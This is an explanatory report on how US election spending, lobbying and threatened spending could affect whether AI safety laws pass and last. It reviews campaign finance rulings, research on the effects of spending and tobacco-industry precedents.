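# Industry election spending and whether AI safety regulation can last

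## How election money works and what it could change

Companies and their investors spend money on American elections through several legal channels, the largest of which have no upper limit. Industries that expected new regulation, including tobacco, fossil fuels, ride-hailing and cryptocurrency, have used these channels to elect friendly lawmakers, defeat hostile ones, and pass or block ballot measures, which are proposed laws that voters decide on directly. In 2025 and 2026 the artificial intelligence industry began doing the same, on two opposing sides. Acceleration-aligned groups want light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws, while safety-aligned groups want binding safety duties for AI developers. People and companies in the industry supply most of the money for both. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether such spending changes who wins, changes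 only how lawmakers behave, or does neither. The answer bears on whether laws on the most capable AI systems can pass and last.

### Capped gifts and uncapped spending

Federal law lets an individual give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in the 2025–2026 elections, according to *Contribution limits*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rules. Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 across the two. Donors may also give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects money and gives it to candidates under its own limits.

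These caps do not apply to independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as spending on messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate and are not made in cooperation with, or at the request of, any candidate or party. Individuals, companies and unions may spend unlimited amounts this way, but foreign nationals and federal contractors are barred from making independent expenditures.

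The FEC decides whether an ad was made in cooperation with a campaign by looking at who paid for it, what it contains, and what contact the payer had with the campaign. A substantial private discussion of the campaign's plans is enough to make an ad "coordinated", as is hiring a consultant who worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days and who passes on what they learned there. The cost of a coordinated ad counts against the contribution limits. A friendly group can generally still build its own ads around messages the campaign posts on its public website.

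Two court rulings in 2010 gave this system its present shape, but they rest on an older distinction between giving money to candidates and spending it independently. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld caps on contributions to candidates because a large contribution can be part of a corrupt bargain. It struck down caps on independent spending, reasoning that money spent without arrangement with a candidate is worth less to the candidate and harder to trade for a favor. Wealthy individuals could therefore spend unlimited amounts independently long before 2010, but corporations and unions could not use their general funds to do so.

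*Citizens United* removed that restriction in January 2010. The case began when the conservative nonprofit Citizens United wanted to offer its film attacking Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. The Court's majority opinion (*Citizens United v. FEC*, 2010, Justia) held that the government may not ban independent expenditures by corporations. It defined corruption narrowly, as a direct exchange of "dollars for political favors", and concluded that independent spending does not cause it. The Court left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and the rules that make spenders identify themselves.

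Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the $5,000 limit on what each individual could give SpeechNow, a group that wanted to pool donations for independent ads. According to the FEC's summary, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. The court upheld the requirement that the group register and report its donors. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* notes that the decision led to super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums, including corporate money, to spend on independent expenditures, and must report their donors.

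Big outside money predates 2010. The *Citizens United* majority noted that 24 individuals had given $142 million to outside groups in the 2004 elections. The two rulings allowed corporations to spend from their treasuries and gave everyone a simple, lawful vehicle for outside spending.

The limits loosened further on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Caps on contributions to the candidates remain. Two weeks after the decision, the Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) described its practical effects as still in flux.

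### Nonprofits and lobbying

Super PACs must name their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden if it first passes through another organization, usually a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These nonprofits don't have to disclose where their money came from, as the watchdog group CREW explains. They can spend on elections directly or give to super PACs, which then report only the nonprofit's name.

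Nonprofits and shell companies that hide their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, nearly double the record set in 2020, according to *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden* (Petry, 2026). Because these donors are hidden, any total for what an industry spends on elections is a minimum.

Lobbying is the other main channel, and it runs all year. A company can spend an unlimited amount on people who argue its case directly to lawmakers and their staff. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by about the middle of 2026. The two totals are similar in size but not directly comparable, since the four companies also lobby on taxes, trade and many other issues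 besides AI. A firm that spends on elections usually lobbies the same lawmakers too.

### Which elections decide things

Most members of Congress are elected in two stages. Voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, and the nominees face each other in the general election in November. Many districts are safe seats, meaning they lean so heavily toward one party that its primary in effect picks the officeholder. For example, WYSU described the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, as likely to settle who would replace the retiring member.

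A safe seat can still have a competitive race, but it will be in the primary. Outside money plausibly has more effect there because fewer people vote, many of the candidates are unfamiliar, and the candidates all share a party label, so voters cannot use it to choose between them.

This matters for reading the numbers that spending groups publish about themselves. Suppose a group endorses 40 nominees in November, all in seats that their party holds 95 percent of the time. It should expect 38 wins even if it spends nothing. Its win rate, the share of its backed candidates who won, would be 95 percent, but that would not measure the effect of its money. The example is plausible, since *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections by late October.

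Many states let voters pass or repeal laws through ballot measures, although there is no national equivalent. These measures involve no candidate who could be corrupted, as courts define corruption, and the Supreme Court protected corporate spending on them as early as 1978. In November 2024, Maine voters used a ballot measure to limit super PACs. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, the law barred anyone from giving a committee more than $5,000 a year for independent expenditures in state and local races.

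### Four routes from money to law

Election spending can affect laws only by influencing voters or officeholders. It could plausibly do so in four ways, each of which should leave different evidence.

**Changing who wins.** Money has an electoral effect when ads help elect a candidate who votes differently from the way the loser would have. If this is the main way money changes policy, spenders should concentrate on competitive races, and their candidates should do better there than similar candidates without the money. The ads need not mention the industry, since any message that moves votes will work. Policy should change when new members take their seats, while returning members vote much as they did before.

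Election spending against one lawmaker can deter colleagues who fear being targeted next. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United*, warned that politicians who believe a corporation can end their careers may be "cowed into silence" about it. The crypto network Fairshake, which spent heavily in 2024, became the model for this approach by building a very large fund, punishing opponents and rewarding friends in both parties. Researcher Molly White told WYSU, in an interview about the AI groups, that she expected the winning side to use its victories to threaten other candidates.

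If election spending works by deterrence, sitting lawmakers should change their behavior, including those nobody has spent money against. The change should come soon after a well-publicized defeat, and it should be strongest among members who face a difficult next election and weakest among those who are retiring. Much of it will be inaction, such as not introducing a bill. The prospect of spending may be enough to cause it, even if the money is never spent.

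**Access.** Supporting a lawmaker may get a company a chance to make its case rather than a vote. A company seeking access would sensibly support safe incumbents on the relevant committees, and would give to both parties. Stevens also argued that groups seeking legislative benefits have reason to back officeholders who can already provide them and will probably be reelected. The effects should appear in the wording of bills (an exemption, a narrower definition, a later start date) more than in final votes.

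The *Citizens United* majority held that access is not corruption and that there was only "scant evidence" that independent expenditures even win a lawmaker's gratitude. It noted that an earlier case had produced a record of more than 100,000 pages without one direct example of a vote traded for such spending. That record is decent evidence against explicit bargains but much weaker evidence against deterrence or access, because neither requires a bargain.

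**Changing public opinion.** Advertising might change what voters think about an issue, or its salience, which is how much it counts when they choose a candidate. To do either, the ads have to discuss the issue. Polls should move first, and more in places that saw the ads. Lawmakers should then follow their voters, whether or not they received any money. The ads may also hurt an unpopular industry by drawing attention to it. The effect of ads on opinion can be seen most directly in ballot measures, because the voters who see the ads also decide the law.

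The last three routes can all produce a legislative effect, meaning a change in what officeholders propose, support, weaken or avoid. An industry could therefore get the law it wants even if it loses most of the races it enters. Winning most of them could also have no legislative effect, if the winners it backed already agreed with it or if the issue never comes to a vote.

### Why the routes are hard to tell apart

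Donors like to back candidates who are going to win anyway, which produces high win rates even if the money has no effect on the result. A group may also create the opposite bias by rushing money to an ally who is in trouble, because heavy spending will then correlate with losing even if every dollar helped.

Donors also choose people who already agree with them. If members who received crypto money vote for crypto bills more often than members who did not, the money may have changed their votes, or the industry may have chosen them based on their past statements. Having many industry employees in a district may also both attract the money and lead the lawmaker to favor the bill. Comparing a member's position before and after the money arrives helps, but it can still mislead if the whole party was shifting at the time.

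If two groups spend equal amounts for and against a candidate, the result may look the same as if neither had spent anything, even though either group alone might have decided the race. Stevens reported that some companies had asked Congress to restrict their own election ads, partly because they feared an "ever-escalating arms race" with competitors. A company in that position might rationally keep spending with no visible effect, because stopping would leave its rival's spending unopposed.

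Finally, a single campaign can affect policy in several ways at once. Spending heavily to defeat one opponent can remove that lawmaker, frighten the lawmaker's colleagues and give the industry's lobbyists better access. If a bill then dies in committee, any of these effects could explain it, or the bill might have failed anyway. The most useful evidence comes from comparing groups for which these explanations predict different outcomes: retiring members and those seeking reelection, lawmakers in close races and those in safe ones, and lawmakers who changed position and those who never needed to.

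### Frontier AI rules, preemption and durability

Frontier AI rules are laws aimed at developers of the most capable AI models. They may require a company to publish a safety plan, report incidents or test its models. For example, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. States have passed such laws while efforts in Congress stalled.

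That makes preemption a central issue. Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, as when a federal statute voids a state law. Congress can replace state laws with a national standard, strict or lenient, or it can bar states from regulating and set no standard itself. It can also set a minimum and let states go further, which preempts very little. Supporters of a federal moratorium on AI regulation failed to attach one to the 2025 budget bill, and the Brennan Center (2025) reported that they were already planning another attempt.

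A law is durable if it stays in force, with its main duties, funding and enforcement intact, after political power changes hands. It needs a majority only once to pass, often when the public is paying attention, but it must then survive every later attempt to undo it, and the companies it regulates have a lasting reason to keep trying. A new legislature can repeal the law or postpone its duties, and a governor can leave the enforcing agency without staff. Courts can also block a law, even one with broad support. Maine's cap on super PAC gifts passed with a record number of votes in November 2024, and a federal judge blocked it in July 2025, relying on *Citizens United* and the appeals rulings that followed. Equal Citizens (2025), arguing for the law, replied that the Supreme Court has consistently upheld limits on contributions, as opposed to spending. A federal appeals court in Boston heard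 the case in late July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). Long-standing laws are vulnerable too. The Supreme Court upheld the party spending caps in 2001, but they were struck down in June 2026.

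## What research has measured about spending, votes and lawmakers

Because donors favor likely winners, researchers have looked for cases where spending differs but the candidates or voters are the same. They have mostly found small effects on votes in general elections, and larger ones where voters know little about the candidates. Studies of lawmakers have found some evidence that donors get better access, but little evidence that their gifts change lawmakers' votes or policy. Nearly all this work measures money that was actually spent. Separate theories cover money that an interest group only threatens to spend.

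### Spending and votes

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, studied US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. A candidate's talent and fit with the district stay roughly the same between contests, so Levitt could compare the change in spending with the change in votes. Earlier studies had typically found that spending helped challengers a great deal and incumbents hardly at all. Levitt's estimate of the effect for challengers was about a tenth as large, and he concluded that spending has "an extremely small impact" on results for incumbents and challengers alike.

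Levitt's method controls only for factors that stay the same between races. A challenger who has become better known since the first race, for example, may attract more money and more votes as a result. Rematches are also unusual, and Levitt's data long predate super PACs. Other researchers have used different corrections and found that incumbents' spending has sizable effects, so his estimate is at the low end of a disputed range.

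Experiments avoid the problem of candidate quality because chance decides which voters hear from the campaign. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Most tested mail, phone calls or visits to voters' homes. The average effect of contact in the last two months before a general election was zero. Their best guess was that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they thought the evidence supported was one in 175.

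Rival campaigns can't have produced these results by cancelling out each other's persuasion. An opposing campaign doesn't know which voters the researchers left out, so it can't aim its reply only at the ones who got the message. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most people choose by party label. By the autumn, voters have already heard most of what they care to know about the candidates, and they usually agree with their own party on the issues.

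The exceptions fit this explanation fairly well. Contact many months before a general election did persuade voters, according to surveys taken right afterward, but the effect faded before election day in the studies that checked. Campaigns also had some success when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they invested heavily in finding voters who would object to those positions. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow, contact had clear effects. Nearly all of those contests were competitive, so competition alone doesn't make persuasion fail.

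The experiments' main weakness as evidence about super PACs is that few of them tested television or online advertising. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that these ads also had zero effect, but they had less evidence for this.

In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) counted the broadcast ads that ran for each side in the last two months of more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. They used two methods. First, they compared neighboring counties in the same state that receive different television stations. Such counties tend to be similar, but one may see many more ads for the Democrat than the other. Second, they tracked every county for which they had data over time, while allowing for statewide swings.

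The ranges below show the results from the two methods.

| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

Ads have more effect in less prominent races because voters know less about the candidates beforehand. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15 percent of people couldn't place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 47 percent for House candidates. Sides and colleagues also found that ads worked mainly by changing people's views of the candidates and had little effect on which party's supporters turned out.

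These effects are small, but they can decide a close race. A House candidate with a lead of 1,000 ads would gain 0.8 or 0.9 points, enough to turn 49.5 percent of the vote into a narrow win. The same lead would not change the winner in a district that splits 60–40. Sides and colleagues estimate that an extra vote costs about $125 in races for governor, $200 in Senate races and $365 in presidential races. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would therefore be worth about 10,000 votes. But such advantages are hard to get because the two sides usually match each other's advertising. Sides and colleagues do not claim that ads often change the winner.

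The study leaves out primaries, cable and online ads. It also counts an outside group's ad as equal to a candidate's own, though its effect may be larger or smaller. Still, the study's results are closer to those of the experiments than the word "zero" suggests. One voter in 175 is a little under 0.6 percentage points, and a lead of 500 ads in a House race would shift the vote by less than that.

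Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) estimated in *The Business of American Democracy* that *Citizens United* raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states. Before the ruling, some states banned corporations and unions from spending independently on state races and others did not. The ruling voided the bans, so the researchers could use states that never had one as a comparison group.

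That is a large effect, and it appears in the kind of low-profile race where Sides and colleagues' results suggest it would. But the ruling came in January 2010, at the start of a very good year for Republicans. If states with bans were already moving toward the party faster than other states, the comparison would wrongly credit the ruling with some of the shift. It also cannot separate the effect of corporate spending from that of union spending, because the ruling freed both. The Roosevelt Institute's *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025) used the same natural experiment to link the ruling to more pro-business state policy, so its finding has the same weakness.

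Research on super PACs is harder to interpret because they choose their own races. Barton (2026), in *Illinois' Democratic Primaries*, drew on three decades of congressional primary data to argue that super PACs target primaries because few people vote and name recognition matters so much. Outside groups spent a record $46 million on New York City's 2025 elections, but Citizens Union (2025), a civic group, found that they failed to elect their preferred candidates in most of the competitive primaries. Both could be right, since advertising may shift a primary vote by several points and still leave a weak candidate well behind.

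### Gifts, meetings and votes in Congress

If contributions reliably bought policy, companies should give far more than they do. The US sugar program restricts imports and subsidizes domestic producers. Government auditors estimated that it was worth over $1 billion to the industry in 1998, according to *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013). Sugar companies' political committees gave $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Few investments pay so well, so either the contributions weren't buying the program or something else was adding to their influence.

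In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder favored the view that campaign contributions buy very little. Only one in four of the studies they reviewed supported the idea that contributions buy lawmakers' votes. Their own analysis found little relationship between money and votes after accounting for lasting differences between lawmakers and between their constituencies. They also noted that campaign giving rises with income and hadn't grown as a share of the economy in a century. People's spending on things they enjoy follows roughly the same pattern, which suggests that many donors give to take part in politics without expecting a return.

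This finding is good evidence against a simple trade of money for votes, but it is less informative about steady influence. If an industry has had the same hold over a lawmaker for a decade, an analysis that removes lasting differences between lawmakers also removes the effect of that hold. Roll-call votes also come late in the process, so they miss any influence that deters lawmakers from introducing a bill.

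An experiment offers firmer evidence on access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members. Everyone due to attend had donated to campaigns, but the organization chose at random which offices to tell. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew the visitors were donors. Of the offices told only that the visitors were constituents, 2.4 percent offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog.

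These were ordinary donors with no history of large gifts. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, the two researchers argued that big donors must get access even more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, or whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Offices may not have been thinking about money. The researchers acknowledged, in remarks quoted by ThinkProgress, that staff might expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote.

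The result may not extend to other kinds of officials either. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public-records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. But officials are legally required to answer records requests and can choose whom to meet, so this finding only partly contradicts the congressional result.

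In their 2020 study, *Quid Pro Quo?*, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared the stock performance of companies whose favored candidates had narrowly won with that of companies whose candidates had narrowly lost. Because a close result is partly luck, the two groups should otherwise be alike. They found that firms do not, on average, benefit when a candidate they funded wins, as they explained in a brief for the Cato Institute.

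The study mostly concerns small, capped gifts. The Public Affairs Council, an association for corporate lobbying and public affairs staff, pointed out that $10,000 per election cycle is not much money to buy access, then a change in behavior, and then a policy. An industry super PAC can spend a thousand times that amount on one race. The Council also noted that the study had limited data from after *Citizens United*.

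Another limitation is that comparing winners with losers detects influence only if the funded candidate would treat the company better than the opponent would. If the company had already won the support of both candidates, it would not care which one was elected, and the study would find no influence.

### Influence by threat

A company could use threats to make both candidates comply. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants to be reelected and would choose good policies if left alone. In the model, once an interest group can harass the policymaker, good policies survive in only some circumstances, even if the policymaker is neither corrupt nor incompetent. Di Tella told ProMarket that the older theory implied that honest regulators who refuse money are enough for good regulation. But he had known officials who took no money and still avoided confronting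 powerful interests because they expected smear campaigns or long lawsuits.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models bribes and punishments together. In the model, threats make public office less rewarding, so over time fewer able people seek it.

Chamon and Kaplan applied the idea to campaign money in a model where two candidates decide how far to support a policy that an industry wants and voters mildly dislike. Campaign spending wins over some voters. Unlike in earlier models, the industry can make its contribution to one candidate depend on what the opponent does.

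In their example, the industry offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. She would be $2,000 ahead if she accepted and $10,000 behind if she refused, a difference of $12,000, so she gives the industry as much support as an ordinary $12,000 gift would have bought. The weaker candidate is already $2,000 behind and would be $10,000 behind if he refused, so he responds as he would to an $8,000 gift. The industry gets $20,000 worth of support from the two candidates, but public records show only a $2,000 gift.

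Whether the industry gives anything at all depends on how close the race is. Let θ (theta) stand for how much more the industry cares about the policy than voters do. In the model, the industry gives nothing when a candidate's chance of losing lies between

1/2 − 1/(2θ) and 1/2 + 1/(2θ).

If θ is 5, that covers every race in which each candidate has a 40 to 60 percent chance of winning. In these races the industry can threaten both candidates at no cost and get support from both. In a more lopsided race the underdog's promises are worth little, so the industry pays the favorite and uses the underdog as the threat. Money also buys more policy when few voters follow the issue, because a candidate can then concede more before losing a given number of votes.

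Chamon and Kaplan checked the model against House elections from 1984 to 1990. In races that the winner took with 51 percent or less, groups without a party loyalty split only 7.4 percent of their money between the two candidates. Standard models implied that they should split it about evenly in races this close. Together, these groups gave an average of about $182,000 to each candidate who won easily and $133,000 to each candidate in a closer race, in 2010 dollars. Partisan groups gave more to candidates in closer races, as one would expect if they were trying to change who won.

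This supports the model but does not establish that anyone felt threatened, because a company that only wanted meetings would also give to safe winners and ignore their opponents. Chamon and Kaplan admit that explicit threats are hard to document. Their model also includes only one interest group and leaves out primaries, a serious omission because primaries decide so many seats.

The model changes how one should read the null result in Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch. In the model, both candidates in a close race support the industry equally, so a company would gain nothing from either one winning. The null result is therefore what one would see whether threats worked or money had no influence at all.

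Stock prices are harder to reconcile with Chamon and Kaplan's model. In the model, tighter limits on giving always weaken the industry, so companies that depend on political influence should lose value when the rules tighten. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* tracked the shares of affected firms around major regulatory decisions, which covered hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and found no apparent effect. Perhaps investors expected companies to find another channel for the money. If so, the result is not evidence for or against the model.

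### A worked example of deterrence

All the numbers here are invented. A House member is deciding whether to vote for a bill that a rich industry opposes and few voters follow. She likes the bill, enough to accept a fall of 0.1 percentage points in her chance of reelection. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the industry will attack her for voting yes, and that an attack would lower her chance of reelection by 4 points. Her expected loss is

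5% × 4 points = 0.2 points.

That is twice what the vote is worth to her, so she avoids it. In general, she backs down whenever the chance of an attack multiplied by its damage exceeds the value she places on the vote.

Advertising does not have to be very powerful to cut a candidate's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. Suppose she expects 55 percent of the vote, and such forecasts typically miss by about five points. Her chance of winning is then about 84 percent. Losing 0.8 points of vote share, roughly what Sides and colleagues' estimates imply for a 1,000-ad deficit, would cut it to about 80 percent. That drop can worry her even though an effect this small would not decide most elections.

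| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of attack | Expected loss | Value of the vote | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible attack | 1% | 0.04 points | 0.1 points | Votes yes |
| After a colleague is attacked | 5% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | Backs down |
| After the attack, on an issue voters follow | 5% | 0.2 points | 1 point | Votes yes |

Now suppose that 200 members like the bill, and that the value they place on the vote is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 points. If they all put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, only the 16 who care least back down. The industry then spends $10 million attacking one colleague, and everyone else raises their estimate to 5 percent. Now 80 back down, so one attack has changed the behavior of 64 lawmakers. It may have this effect even if the attacked member wins.

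The 5 percent estimate would be reasonable if the industry could pay for six more attacks, since 120 members still support the bill. With the same six attacks, the risk to each supporter would be 3 percent if all 200 backed the bill and 7.5 percent if 80 did. Below 80, support would collapse in this example, because every departure raises the risk for those who remain and persuades more of them to leave. A party that holds its members together can therefore protect them, but Di Tella told ProMarket that in the cases he had observed, parties often left reformers to face the attacks alone.

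Campaign finance records for this imaginary Congress would show $10 million spent against one candidate and nothing spent for or against the 64 lawmakers who changed course. Comparing members who had faced industry spending with members who hadn't would also be misleading, because those who hadn't were responding to the same threat.

Chamon and Kaplan's figures for the sugar industry show how the same money can back threats against many lawmakers at once. The industry's political committees gave $1.2 million to House candidates in the 1998 elections. Eleven of the committees also had at least $10,000 left over, the most that each could give one candidate. Together, those eleven could credibly threaten to give $110,000 to an opponent of any House winner. Threats across all 435 seats would total about $48 million, 40 times what the industry's committees gave, although the eleven could have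 carried out only a few of them. Independent spending has no such cap, so Chamon and Kaplan expected *Citizens United* to increase interest groups' influence and thought that the largest groups might even spend less as a result.

The example leaves out two things that would weaken deterrence. A rival group might promise to defend anyone the industry attacks, which would reduce or perhaps remove the damage. Voters might also start paying attention. Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2025), in *Sleeping with the enemy?*, found that when international events made a foreign government unpopular, US politicians with close ties to it lost local campaign donations and became less willing than others to praise it in speeches. Foreign governments are an unusual kind of interest group, but the finding supports the idea that public attention hurts politicians who side with one.

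### What would refute the threat model

The model is hard to disprove because its supporters can treat heavy industry spending as intimidation and explain an absence of spending by saying the threat was enough. It is testable only when it predicts who will change their behavior and when.

If election spending deters lawmakers, mild supporters of a bill should go quiet after a well-publicized attack, while strong supporters mostly hold firm. If retiring members abandon the bill just as quickly, fear of the next election is not the reason. Deterrence should also fade if the attacked member wins easily or the group behind the attack runs out of money, because the expected loss from supporting the bill falls. Some former supporters should then return. If support stays low after the danger has passed, that would suggest another cause, such as a change of mind or a decision by party leaders.

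Chamon and Kaplan's version of the model would be undermined if industries regularly gave to both candidates in the same race, since the model treats that as a waste of money. Interviews and internal messages could also provide evidence, because staff often know why their office dropped a bill. The strongest evidence against the general model would be comparable lawmakers continuing to sponsor the same kind of bill at the same rate after a large and widely noticed attack, even though all of them faced reelection and none had been promised protection.

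## Tobacco: influence in legislatures and mixed results at the ballot box

Tobacco companies spent decades giving money to lawmakers and advertising against ballot measures. In California they once put almost the same proposal to both the legislature and the voters, which allows an unusually direct comparison of their influence on each. Lawmakers who took more tobacco money sided with the industry more often, but the best-designed studies suggest that this was mostly because the industry gave to people who already agreed with it. The industry usually lost when voters decided, although it won some expensive campaigns over cigarette taxes.

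### Contributions and lawmakers' votes

In June 1993 the California Assembly voted 42 to 34 for AB 996, a bill to replace local smoking rules with a weak statewide standard. *Undermining Popular Government* (Aguinaga, Macdonald and colleagues, 1995) found that members who voted yes had received an average of $22,970 from the tobacco industry since 1976, compared with $5,693 for those who voted no. The bill died in the state Senate. The industry then put a nearly identical proposal on the November 1994 ballot as Proposition 188, which lost in every Assembly district but one. Of the 76 members who had voted on AB 996, 41 had voted the opposite way from most voters in their district.

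Aguinaga and colleagues saw this as evidence that contributors mattered more to the Assembly than constituents did. It does show that many members had voted differently from how their districts voted in November 1994. But 17 months and an expensive campaign separated the two votes, and few people would have heard of AB 996 when the Assembly passed it. Members may have misjudged public opinion or assumed that voters wouldn't notice.

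Stanton Glantz, who worked on that study, had already tested the link statistically. He and Michael Begay concluded in a 1994 article that tobacco contributions were affecting policymaking in California. Monardi and Glantz extended the test to other states in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?* (1998). They scored each legislator's tobacco policy position using a survey of people who worked on tobacco issues in that state. Legislators who received more tobacco money had more pro-industry scores, even after the researchers allowed for party, majority status and leadership positions. In California, the link also held after allowing for constituents' attitudes.

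Individual scores in California fit the pattern only partly. State Senator Diane Watson, who had taken $300 from the industry since 1976, scored 10, the end of the scale closest to the health groups' position. Senator Ken Maddy had taken $127,975 and scored 2.43. But Assembly member Curt Pringle scored almost as low, 2.67, after taking only $13,500. The raters may also have known who took tobacco money and given those legislators lower scores because of it.

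The bigger problem is reverse causation, since a company has good reason to give money to legislators who already vote its way. Monardi and Glantz tried to solve this by estimating two equations together, one for how money affects behavior and one for how behavior attracts money. The method can separate the two only if some factor changes how much money a legislator gets without otherwise affecting how the legislator votes. Such factors are hard to find. An expensive race, for example, might bring in more tobacco money but also make a legislator more cautious about raising taxes.

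The best-known study of Congress does less to rule out reverse causation. *Where there's smoke there's money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) examined how 527 members voted on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000. The members had received $6.8 million from tobacco PACs, an average of $12,956 each. Republicans voted with the industry 73 percent of the time and Democrats 23 percent. Each additional $10,000 was associated with a 9.8 percent higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and a 3.5 percent higher likelihood among Republicans.

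Luke and Krauss controlled for party, state and the amount of tobacco farming in the state, but they compared different members at one point in time. The stronger link among Democrats could therefore reflect which Democrats the industry chose to fund. They also totaled contributions from 1993 to 2000, so some of the money came after the votes it was used to explain.

*Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000* (Wright 2004) disputed the effect of contributions, finding that members' general views on business and regulation better explained the industry's success. Contributions had only a sporadic and limited effect on cigarette taxes and regulation, and had clearer influence only on farm issues such as tobacco price supports. Few voters outside tobacco country follow price supports, so this exception fits the idea that contributions have more influence where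 the public isn't paying attention.

Accounting for ideology removes one important source of bias, but Wright's results still can't fully separate gifts that changed votes from gifts that rewarded them. Bergan (2010), in *Estimating the Effect of Tobacco Contributions on Legislative Behavior Using Panel Data*, used a stronger design that followed the same California legislators over time and used better substitutes for chance variation in contributions. He found no effect on support for the industry, although Glantz and Begay had reported an effect in the same legislature.

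Bergan's result deserves the most weight on reverse causation, although a comparison over time would miss any influence that stayed constant.

Tobacco money may occasionally have changed who held a seat. In 1994 the industry gave a total of $128,000 to seven Republican challengers to sitting California legislators. Aguinaga and colleagues credit a large last-minute gift with helping one of them, Steve Kuykendall, unseat Assembly member Betty Karnette, but they don't estimate how many votes it moved. Her defeat weakened one of the industry's most powerful allies, the Democratic speaker Willie Brown, who had taken more tobacco money than any other state legislator in the country.

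### Six votes in California

California's legislature needs a two-thirds majority to raise taxes, so health groups took tobacco taxes directly to voters. The industry also used the ballot, first to try to pass its own law and later to challenge another. The table covers six of these contests, with dollar figures not adjusted for inflation.

| Proposition | Effect of a yes vote | Industry spending | Health side's spending | Result (yes–no, %) |
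|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (1988) | Raise the tax by 25¢ a pack | $21.4 million | $1.6 million | Passed, 58–42 |
| 188 (1994) | Replace local smoking rules with a weak state standard | $18.9 million | $1.3 million, plus separate foundation ads | Failed, 29–71 |
| 86 (2006) | Raise the tax by $2.60 | $66.3 million | $16.2 million | Failed, 48–52 |
| 29 (2012) | Raise the tax by $1 | About $47 million | About $12 million | Failed by less than a point |
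| 56 (2016) | Raise the tax by $2 | $71 million | About $35 million | Passed, 64–36 |
| 31 (2022) | Keep a ban on selling most flavored tobacco | Less than the health side | More than the industry | Passed, 63–37 |

The spending figures for 1988 and 2006 come from *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives*, a chapter in a National Cancer Institute monograph, and those for 1994 come from Aguinaga and colleagues. For 2012, Capitol Weekly's *Smoke and mirrors* reported that the industry and its allies outspent supporters by about 4 to 1. Capital & Main's *After the Vote* put the 2016 ratio at 2 to 1.

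Industry spending alone can't explain these results. The companies outspent health groups by more than 13 to 1 in 1988 and 1994 and lost both times, but they won in 2006 and 2012 with an advantage of about 4 to 1. They also made much the same argument in winning and losing campaigns. In 1988 they warned that the proposed tax would enrich doctors, and in 2012 they warned that the proceeds of that year's proposed tax would go to for-profit companies.

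Comparing spending with results can also mislead, because the industry chose which measures to spend heavily against. In 2004 it spent only $104,000 against a tax increase in Montana and $112,000 against one in Colorado, because early support for both was high. Both passed with more than 60 percent of the vote. If the industry had spent heavily against them and still lost, money would look even less effective than it does.

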